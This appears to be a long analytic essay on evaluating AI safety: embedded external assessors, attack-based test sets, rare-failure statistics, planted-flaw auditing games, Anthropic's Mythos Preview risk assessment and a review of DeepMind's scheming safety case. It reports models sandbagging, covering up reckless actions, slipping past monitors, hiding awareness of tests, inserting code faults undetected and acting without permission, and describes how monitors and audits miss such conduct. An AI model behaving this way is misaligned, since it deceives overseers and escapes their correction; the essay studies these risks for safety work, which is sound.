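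Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture might still do excellent work, but if it found nothing wrong, readers would have to allow for its interest in keeping a valuable partner.

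OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; METR sets priorities within the run |
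| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

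Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they meet. The magazine may have an interest of its own, since it discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but readers can check its main point against Apollo's published terms.

The rules on publication matter as much as the access. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that the monitoring system had been off. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential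 information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is essential that it has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. I agree, because the value of a report that finds no problems depends on what the assessors could examine. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion but adds that it could not examine some internal deployments, a reviewer knows which part of the claim still lacks evidence. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise, and the terms support both judgements.

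### Turning finds into tests

When searchers find a successful attack, the developer can add it to a fixed set of tests and check whether it still works on the next model. Controlled test results can also guide searchers. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in short conversations but only 90% in long ones, a searcher has good reason to start with long ones.

However, a test set made from successful attacks isn't a fair way to compare models. Suppose searchers collect 200 attacks that work on model A, and only 80 of them work on model B. Model A was bound to fail all 200 because the searchers kept only the attacks that worked on it. If they had spent the same effort on model B, they might have collected 200 attacks that worked on B.

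The attacks also lose their value as tests once developers train against them. Forbes BiH reports that Gray Swan uses data from its contests to train an AI agent that attacks models and a filter that protects them. This makes models safer, but a model may then pass because it was trained on the old attacks. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned of the same problem in its November 2026 advice and recommended new and varied test data.

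A developer can test how much its model has learnt by leaving some attacks out of training. Suppose it trains the model on 100 of the 200 attacks and withholds the rest. If the model then resists all 100 training attacks but fails against 60 of the withheld ones, it has mostly learnt to recognise particular attacks. If it fails against only 5, it has learnt something more general. Even then, it may not resist other kinds of attack, because the withheld attacks came from the same searchers as the training ones and probably resemble them.

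As a partial remedy, Anthropic advises having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. Each conversation then develops differently, so the tested model can't pass by remembering the questions. The evaluator can still set the number of conversations in advance and fail the model for any bad answer. The result is a failure rate against one simulated user, but a determined human may be more inventive.

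Developers have good reason to keep old attacks in their test sets, since later training can undo a fix. To learn how a model would handle attacks nobody has tried yet, they have to search again.

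## What it shows when a search finds nothing

Suppose a developer picks 300 requests at random from those people really send, and its model handles all of them safely. The model could still fail on as many as one request in a hundred. If it fails on a share p of requests, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Any higher failure rate would make the clean run even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly

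p ≤ 3/n

because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 5%.

At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. After 300 clean trials, the developer can't tell whether the model fails at that rate or never fails. To show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once a day, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of requests as real use, and that the evaluator notices every failure. If the evaluator catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If the 300 trials are 30 requests sent ten times each, up to a tenth of all requests could still reliably cause a failure.

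The other assumptions tend to fail once the model is released. People find new uses for it, the developer updates it, and attackers choose requests they expect the safeguards to fail on. Failures also stop being independent once people copy an attack that works.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A developer can therefore learn more from each request by estimating the probability that it will produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than their tests. They could often calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

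Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk to two-thirds. In the pattern they found, it shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. Someone who sent the riskiest of those 100,000 requests a hundred times would probably get the harmful answer, even though nobody saw one during testing.

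Jones and colleagues make a forecast by fitting this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts for the riskiest request were off by a factor of about 50 on average (in logarithmic terms), so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

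Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but covers only one of many ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would get an answer with the keyword more than half the time.

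The method accounts for scale, but it assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt. They also simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would go far beyond what they checked.

Sampling is a slow way to estimate tiny probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) speed it up with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered version one time in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 500 from the altered version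 would contain about 50. Because the alteration made each harmful answer a thousand times more likely, each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. The technique matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues also showed that a model can answer a harmful request safely once and still give a harmful answer when sampled many more times. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With one answer per request, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, 74% got at least one that the grading model marked as harmful. Some of these may be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were safe.

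Small changes in wording can affect the result too. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, another small model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. They had another AI model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and for the riskiest version the estimate was about one in five. An evaluator who tests only one wording of a question could therefore badly misjudge how often users will see harmful answers.

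In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion, by retraining a copy of the model to make the event more common. They used two small models and events whose true probability they could check. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95% of their estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. They held the request fixed, so their estimates cover the randomness in a model's answers but not differences between requests.

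These techniques can also miss failures. If the altered copy reaches a failure by one route and almost never by the others, the estimate will usually be too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that estimates of the rarest events can fall to zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered copy by devoting more of their samples to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure, but this requires a way to identify those answers. An estimate of zero can therefore mean that the failure is extremely rare or that the method never came close to finding it.

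### What a clean result does to the odds

The same doubt arises when a team looks for a hidden flaw and finds nothing. The result is informative only if the team would probably have found a flaw if there was one. The chance of finding a flaw that exists is the search's detection rate.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden flaw, so the chance that any one of them is flawed is 10% before the search. This starting chance is called the prior. If the search has a detection rate of 60% and never raises a false alarm, it finds 60 of the flawed models and misses 40. The other 900 also get a clean result, so 40 of the 940 clean models are flawed, or 4.3%. With a detection rate of 95%, only 5 of 905 are flawed, or 0.6%. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

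P(flaw, given a clean result) = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)]

where d is the detection rate.

| Chance of a flaw before the search | After a clean search, d = 60% | After a clean search, d = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 29% | 4.8% |

If a model was probably sound to begin with, even a poor search that finds nothing can leave less doubt about it than a good search would leave about a model that was probably flawed. So two people who agree on how good a search was can still disagree about whether the model is safe, because they started with different views of how likely it was to be flawed.

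Searching again helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. A different method with a 60% chance of finding each remaining flaw would reduce the number of missed models from 40 to 16, and the chance of a flaw to 1.7%. A second team that repeats the first team's method may miss the same 40.

False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring and an alarm much less worrying. Suppose the search with the 60% detection rate also flags 20% of sound models. Among 100 flawed models and 900 sound ones, it flags 60 flawed models and 180 sound ones, so three in four alarms are false. Taylor and colleagues had such false alarms when they used further training to look for sandbagging.

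### Planting flaws to measure the detection rate

Researchers can't work out a detection rate from real models alone, because they don't know which flaws the searchers missed. They therefore run auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes several of these exercises. Most involved models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, meaning the models acted against their developer's intentions.

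| Planted flaw | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch | People | Found the flaw and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to show ten different quirks | An AI agent alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned through realistic training | An automated audit, then a brief human review | Rated all four worse than the normal versions |
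| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | A person with an AI agent | Found all three and cleared two harmless models |
| A model trained to put faults into code, in a way chosen to be hard for an audit to detect | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed it |

The first exercise, Anthropic's initial work on hidden objectives, was the only major one in which its researchers put extensive effort into making the flaw hard to find. The people who found it used only some of the methods Anthropic later applied to Mythos Preview. This is encouraging, but the exercise involved a single flaw in a much weaker model.

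The numbers are too small to give a precise detection rate. If a search finds seven out of ten flaws, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. If the prior chance of a flaw is 10%, a clean result from that search would lower it to between 1% and 6%. Finding three out of three is also weak evidence, because a search that misses 63% of flaws would still find all three about one time in twenty.

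Across the table, searchers found 15 of 19 flaws. The same rate would apply to real models only if their flaws were the same mixture of easy and hard ones, and if the same people and tools were looking for them. The kinds of flaw that searchers miss matter more than the total. One of the three quirks that the AI agent missed was a tendency to underperform at research, which could do real damage to safety research and is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

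Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers often train the bad behaviour in directly and in a simple form. They could also be harder to find, because an accidental flaw may show up in many situations and the model may not try to hide it. The Sonnet 4 exercise is probably the most realistic, because the researchers used variants of Anthropic's normal training and let the misalignment develop from there. However, the reviewers also found worrying behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the supposedly normal versions. Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained them.

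### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. In its searches, the company had found no sign that the model consistently pursued hidden goals. It concluded that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute to serious harm was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic was less confident in the steps behind this conclusion. It had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of six dangerous actions, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to an outside server. For each action, it listed the factors that reduce the risk and rated each factor moderate or weak.

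The words have no numbers attached, so it's hard to tell how far apart the levels are. The summary in the system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5, at first described the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the main text.

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview rests partly on a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce a model with consistent harmful goals. Earlier models had shown no sign of such goals in heavy use, and Anthropic thought they were too bad at keeping secrets to have hidden them. When its researchers deliberately tried to make models misaligned, small changes to the normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic gave its experience with earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable, and it said this gap also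 limited its confidence in the experiments.

Checks on the training process added some support. Anthropic looked for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power and found none that it considered worrying. But an early version of Mythos Preview scored the exercises, and staff mainly reviewed those it scored above 5 out of 100. If that version had hidden goals, its scores were not a reliable way to choose which exercises to review.

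The prior also depends partly on how reliable earlier searches were. Anthropic could learn from experience that its models lacked hidden goals only if its tests and monitoring would have revealed such goals. If they missed the same kind of hidden goal in each successive model, every clean result would increase confidence in the prior without making it more accurate.

The rest of the conclusion depends on how well the tests would have detected harmful goals in a model that had them. Anthropic had to consider that such a model could have passed by hiding its goals, or because the tests never created a situation that brought them out.

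Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret task while a monitor watched. On one of these tests, the model escaped detection about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length in writing, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably hide its goals throughout the assessment. This argument from inability has the usual weaknesses. The tests did not closely match the dangerous tasks, Anthropic had not trained the model on the tests to draw out its full ability, and it could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down.

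For the second possibility, Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring its own staff's real work with the model, where the model had no test to recognise. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases appeared to cover them up. The most worrying examples came from internal use and not from Anthropic's evaluations, which supports the choice to monitor real work but counts against the tests. The checks before internal use had given only a vague warning of this naturally occurring flaw, and Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it.

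Anthropic's audit missed a planted flaw, and the company responds that it never claimed the audit would catch behaviour that is rare or absent in both the tests and internal use. Staff were not using models in the way that would have triggered this flaw, and Anthropic's separate monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of how the company was using Mythos Preview at the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it would not hold if a new tool changed how staff worked with the model.

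Bayes' rule shows how much the prior matters. Someone who thought hidden goals were as likely as not would need a detection rate of about 99% before a clean result reduced the chance to 1%, while someone who started at 1% would need no search to get there. To establish a 99% detection rate, Anthropic would have to plant about 300 realistic flaws and find all of them, by the same 3/n rule that applies to clean trials. Its exercises fall far short of this. The published evidence on detection is therefore too weak to persuade a person who doesn't already share much of Anthropic's prior.

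In *Claude Mythos*, the outside commentator thezvi accepts that the tests were weak. He thinks the missed flaw confirms that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, if it settled on one during training without anyone noticing. He expects this to become a realistic danger with later models, but he is confident that Anthropic's conclusion about this one is right.

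Anthropic argues that even if Mythos Preview did have harmful goals, Anthropic would probably notice the model acting on them. However, the detection rate of Anthropic's monitoring varies enormously with the attack. The monitor in use at the time flagged every artificial transcript in a set showing dangerous behaviour, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a METR staff member, who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find such a strategy, because it has no information about the monitor's weaknesses and gets no feedback on failed attempts.

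Anthropic also expects that a model that attacked once would usually attack again. If a model has many opportunities to attack and the same small, independent chance of attacking at each, the probability of exactly one attack is at most about 37%. A second attack gives the monitor another chance to catch the model, but monitoring happens after the event, so it can't prevent irreversible damage from the first.

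## How gaps in an argument are found and investigated

Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt an argument a defeater. For example, Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would attack more than once, but a critic could reply that a cunning model would wait for the one attack that mattered and then stop. A defeater like this gives Anthropic something to investigate, which a general complaint that the argument is weak would not.

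### Three kinds of defeater

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sort defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a hospital's network, and cite as evidence that the model failed all 40 attempts on a replica.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a security researcher might produce logs of the model breaking into a real hospital.
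- An undermining defeater discredits the evidence. The evaluators might have run the 40 attempts on an older version of the model by mistake.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The 40 failures might be genuine, but each attempt lasted an hour, and an attacker could let the model run for a week.

Only the researcher's logs are evidence that the claim is false. In the other two cases, the model may still be unable to break in, but the developer no longer has grounds for saying so. Repeating the 40 attempts on the right version would fix the mix-up but not the time limit.

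Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein built a method on this idea, called eliminative argumentation. Confidence in a claim grows as people identify specific reasons to doubt it and remove them. A favourable result counts only if it removes a doubt. Five failed attempts lasting a week each would therefore strengthen the argument more than another 400 lasting an hour each.

One way to express confidence in an argument is to count the doubts removed out of the number identified. A developer that has listed five doubts and removed three scores three out of five, which doesn't mean a 60% probability that the argument is right. If a reviewer then raises a sixth doubt, the score falls to three out of six, although the model is no more dangerous than before. A developer could therefore protect its score by not looking very hard for doubts. The score also gives a doubt about an untidy log file the same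 weight as a doubt about whether the model fails on purpose. A reviewer can learn much more from the list of doubts, with a note of what the developer did about each one.

Answering a doubt takes another argument, which people can also doubt. If the developer points to the version number in the logs, a reviewer can ask whether the software records it correctly. Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, this process can stop when confidence is "indefeasible". That means no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion, though someone still has to judge which doubts are credible.

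### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In its 2025 safety case on scheming, Google DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Since the argument is about ability, DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good.

The argument turns on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. In outline:

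```
The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
├─ To cause severe harm, it would need both
│  ├─ stealth at the level of the most skilled humans
│  └─ basic situational awareness
└─ It lacks at least one of these
   ├─ Results on stealth tasks
   └─ Results on situational-awareness tasks
```

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm, lacking either is enough to make it safe. A critic who shows that the model is stealthy removes one reason to think it is safe, but DeepMind could still rely on the model's lack of situational awareness. To leave the conclusion without support, the critic has to show, for each ability, that the model may have it or that a model could do severe harm without it.

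Six people from outside DeepMind spent about a day a week for three months reviewing this argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published the results in April as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Some of them had never worked on a safety case. The team had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

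Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then divided the work. Two reviewers each checked the logic of every step in one branch and criticised the other's findings. The team also worked out independently how a model inside Google might cause severe harm, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against important parts of the safety case.

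### What the reviewers doubted

The reviewers first had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. In DeepMind's diagram, the top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text around it covers only harm through scheming, and the abstract has the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind didn't define severe harm in the case, and in other work it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore defined it themselves, drawing on a New York law and British government guidance, as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

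"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A model that can change Android's code has many more ways to cause severe harm than one that helps a few researchers with their experiments. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research.

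The reviewers next examined whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supports this premise by comparing the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat modelling behind the comparison and considered it an intuitive analogy. They also doubted that oversight of people carries over to AI, because models work faster and can produce more than anyone has time to check, and copies of the same model may all make the same error at once.

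The next step was to look for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital lost less than the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Neither company had a saboteur, so DeepMind could reply that people who make honest mistakes have nothing to hide. This reply works only if the claim is limited to scheming. DeepMind's diagram covers any severe harm, and the CrowdStrike failure plainly contradicts its premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. Even for scheming, the two cases weaken the premise about stealth. If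 one bad change can get past a company's checks by accident, a scheming model might need only enough stealth to make one bad change look like a mistake.

DeepMind could drop the support that depends on stealth and still rely on situational awareness. It cites two works for the premise that a scheming model needs at least basic situational awareness. According to the reviewers, these works show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a model below the "basic" level is harmless. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases concern stealth, so they don't count against this premise. It may well be true, but DeepMind hasn't given enough support for it.

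The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported the claim that the model lacks these abilities. A result is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. To use invented numbers, suppose a model without stealth would fail the stealth tasks 95% of the time, but a stealthy model would also fail them 50% of the time because the tasks are awkward. A failure would then be weak evidence that the model lacks stealth, since it is less than twice as likely from a model without stealth as from a stealthy one. The reviewers decided not to publish probabilities like these because they thought them too subjective.

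They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on DeepMind's tasks, but weakly supported the claims the argument depends on, about what the model can do in real use. The situational-awareness tasks covered a narrow range. The stealth tasks were partly dependent on one another, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. DeepMind hadn't specified what tools or memory the deployed model would have, and it had no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

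Deliberate underperformance is a more serious concern than the others because it affects both lines of support. If the stealth tasks are badly designed, DeepMind can still point to the results on situational awareness. If a model deliberately failed both sets of tasks, neither set of results would support DeepMind's argument.

The reviewers recommended tighter wording, more realistic tests, an explicit description of the system and a clearer treatment of sandbagging. The table pairs the main doubts with similar fixes.

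| Doubt | Kind | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. | Rebutting | Limit the claim to scheming and justify the level of stealth a schemer would need. |
| The cited works don't show that basic situational awareness is necessary. | Undermining | Work through the paths to severe harm and check whether a model could follow any of them without it. |
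| The model may have failed the tests on purpose. | Undermining | Add tests for sandbagging. |
| The deployed model may have tools and memory that the tested one lacked. | Undercutting | Describe the deployed system and test it in that form. |
| Later models may have the missing abilities. | Undercutting | State which test results or changes would end the case's validity. |

DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it didn't tie this period to anything measurable. This worried the reviewers because the case depends on the model lacking abilities that DeepMind is working to improve. An AI agent that understands its situation is more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want.

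In one counter-case, the reviewers argue that no amount of testing a finished model could justify a decision with such high stakes. They say DeepMind should also provide evidence about how it builds, checks and manages its models, as makers of aircraft and medical devices have to. Feakins and colleagues make a similar argument about safety cases in general.

The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though it may have been only research. They also criticised it for breaking the rules of a method that Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to develop, for instance by using alternative lines of support. An author who never accepted those rules can reasonably set that criticism aside, but the objections about CrowdStrike and sandbagging don't depend on the method.

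### Ranking and resolving doubts

A thorough review can produce dozens of doubts, so the developer has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose ranking doubts by how much each would reduce confidence in the top-level claim, whether it would make the argument logically unsound, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

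They applied their method to part of the cyber inability template, but the hospital claim is a simpler example. A developer could multiply the chance that a doubt is correct by the share of confidence the developer would then lose, and divide by the number of days needed to check. The numbers here are invented.

| Doubt | Chance it is right | Confidence lost if it is | Days to investigate | Expected loss per day |
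|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring program missed some break-ins. | 5% | 100% | 1 | 5 points |
| Real hospitals are easier to attack than the replica. | 50% | 40% | 20 | 1 point |
| The model failed on purpose. | 10% | 100% | 25 | 0.4 points |

The developer would start with the scoring program, even though it is the least likely of these to be a real problem, because one day's work would settle a question that could invalidate the whole argument. The ranking determines only the order, so the developer must still investigate the last doubt, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the evidence is worthless.

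A score like this can also fail to reflect a gap in the logic. If the developer splits attacks into three types and a reviewer thinks of a fourth, the sub-claims no longer imply the claim above them, even if the fourth type is rare. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore count logical soundness separately.

Whoever rates the doubts can influence the order in which they are investigated, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to rate an awkward doubt as unlikely. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company and to have the explicit goal of finding flaws. The DeepMind reviewers add that outsiders should form their own view of the remaining risk before they read the developer's.

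Investigation may show that a doubt was mistaken, and the developer can then record why and move on. If the doubt is right, the developer can respond in several ways.

DeepMind could narrow its claim and argue only that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when certain teams use it with certain tools. The CrowdStrike failure would no longer contradict the claim, but DeepMind would need a separate argument about harm from honest mistakes.

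The developer of the hospital model could add evidence by letting the model run for a week, or by training it on a few correct solutions to see whether its score jumps.

Finding a gap can lead a developer to change the system. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff tried out a model built for long tasks and saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. The new tests matter as much as the repairs because without them OpenAI would have been no better able to notice if the failures came back.

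A developer can accept the doubt openly. DeepMind partly did this by listing several defeaters to its own argument, which few developers do. But it said only that the case would hold in the near future, and the reviewers complain that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs that explanation, because a developer can list known problems and still decide recklessly.

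A developer can also withdraw the case. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it has given up the claim only for this version.

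A developer may also withdraw one part of an argument. When Barrett and colleagues adapted DeepMind's case for their imaginary robotics company, they withdrew DeepMind's justification for relying on oversight. They then had to consider three timing problems for code written by an AI agent. The company might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the model might improve while the claim is still in force, and faulty code might already be running in customers' robots.

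### When authors look for confirmation

All of this depends on somebody raising the doubt. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that because a safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, its authors tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Asking authors to list defeaters only partly addresses her concern, because they will leave out any hazard they have overlooked.

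The best-known example is the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that people working on the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. Their safety case missed serious, long-standing design flaws.

An AI developer can make the same mistake by relying on earlier models' record of causing no serious harm, but Anthropic gave that record less weight when it assessed Mythos Preview.

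Developers also have less time than the people who wrote the Nimrod case. David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned. He wrote in October 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take the care he thinks necessary, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This is one person's view, but Robinson managed the kind of document that Leveson criticizes.

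### Independent review and written dissent

The usual remedy is to have someone who didn't write the case look for its faults. The DeepMind reviewers followed Leveson's advice directly and began by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They name METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, from October 2025 and March 2026, as the closest precedent for their work. These reports concern the risk that Anthropic's models will covertly undermine the company's work or its oversight of them. Both times, METR broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. This helps readers distinguish the steps that a critical outsider found convincing from those that the conclusion may not need.

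Anthropic hasn't promised that every report will get a comprehensive, public external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company's policy is to "work towards a practice of" seeking such reviews. Anthropic could publish several reports without one and still comply with the policy.

Reviewers can do more when they have specific claims to challenge. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will assess four claims during its months inside OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo should probably begin with the claim about detection, because if models can plan subversion without leaving signs in their reasoning, finding no sign of it in tests or internal use is much weaker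 evidence.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 bring in a critic earlier, before or during training. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account, describes the process. Once a safety case is ready, another team member looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The people running the training have to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for immediately pausing all affected runs.

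One strength of this arrangement is that the dissenter needs to persuade only one leader with a veto, rather than a majority, to stop the run. Another is that a developer that has promised to pause when a premise fails has to know which premises it is relying on. The weakness is that the dissenter is a colleague of the people whose work they criticise. OpenAI tries to improve incentives by making the senior leader of a run answerable for its safety case in performance reviews. That leader may want a tough critic, to avoid blame later, or a gentle one, to get the run approved.

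Another limit of the guidelines is that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. thezvi calls them a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, and he worries about relying on lists of risks that people have thought of.

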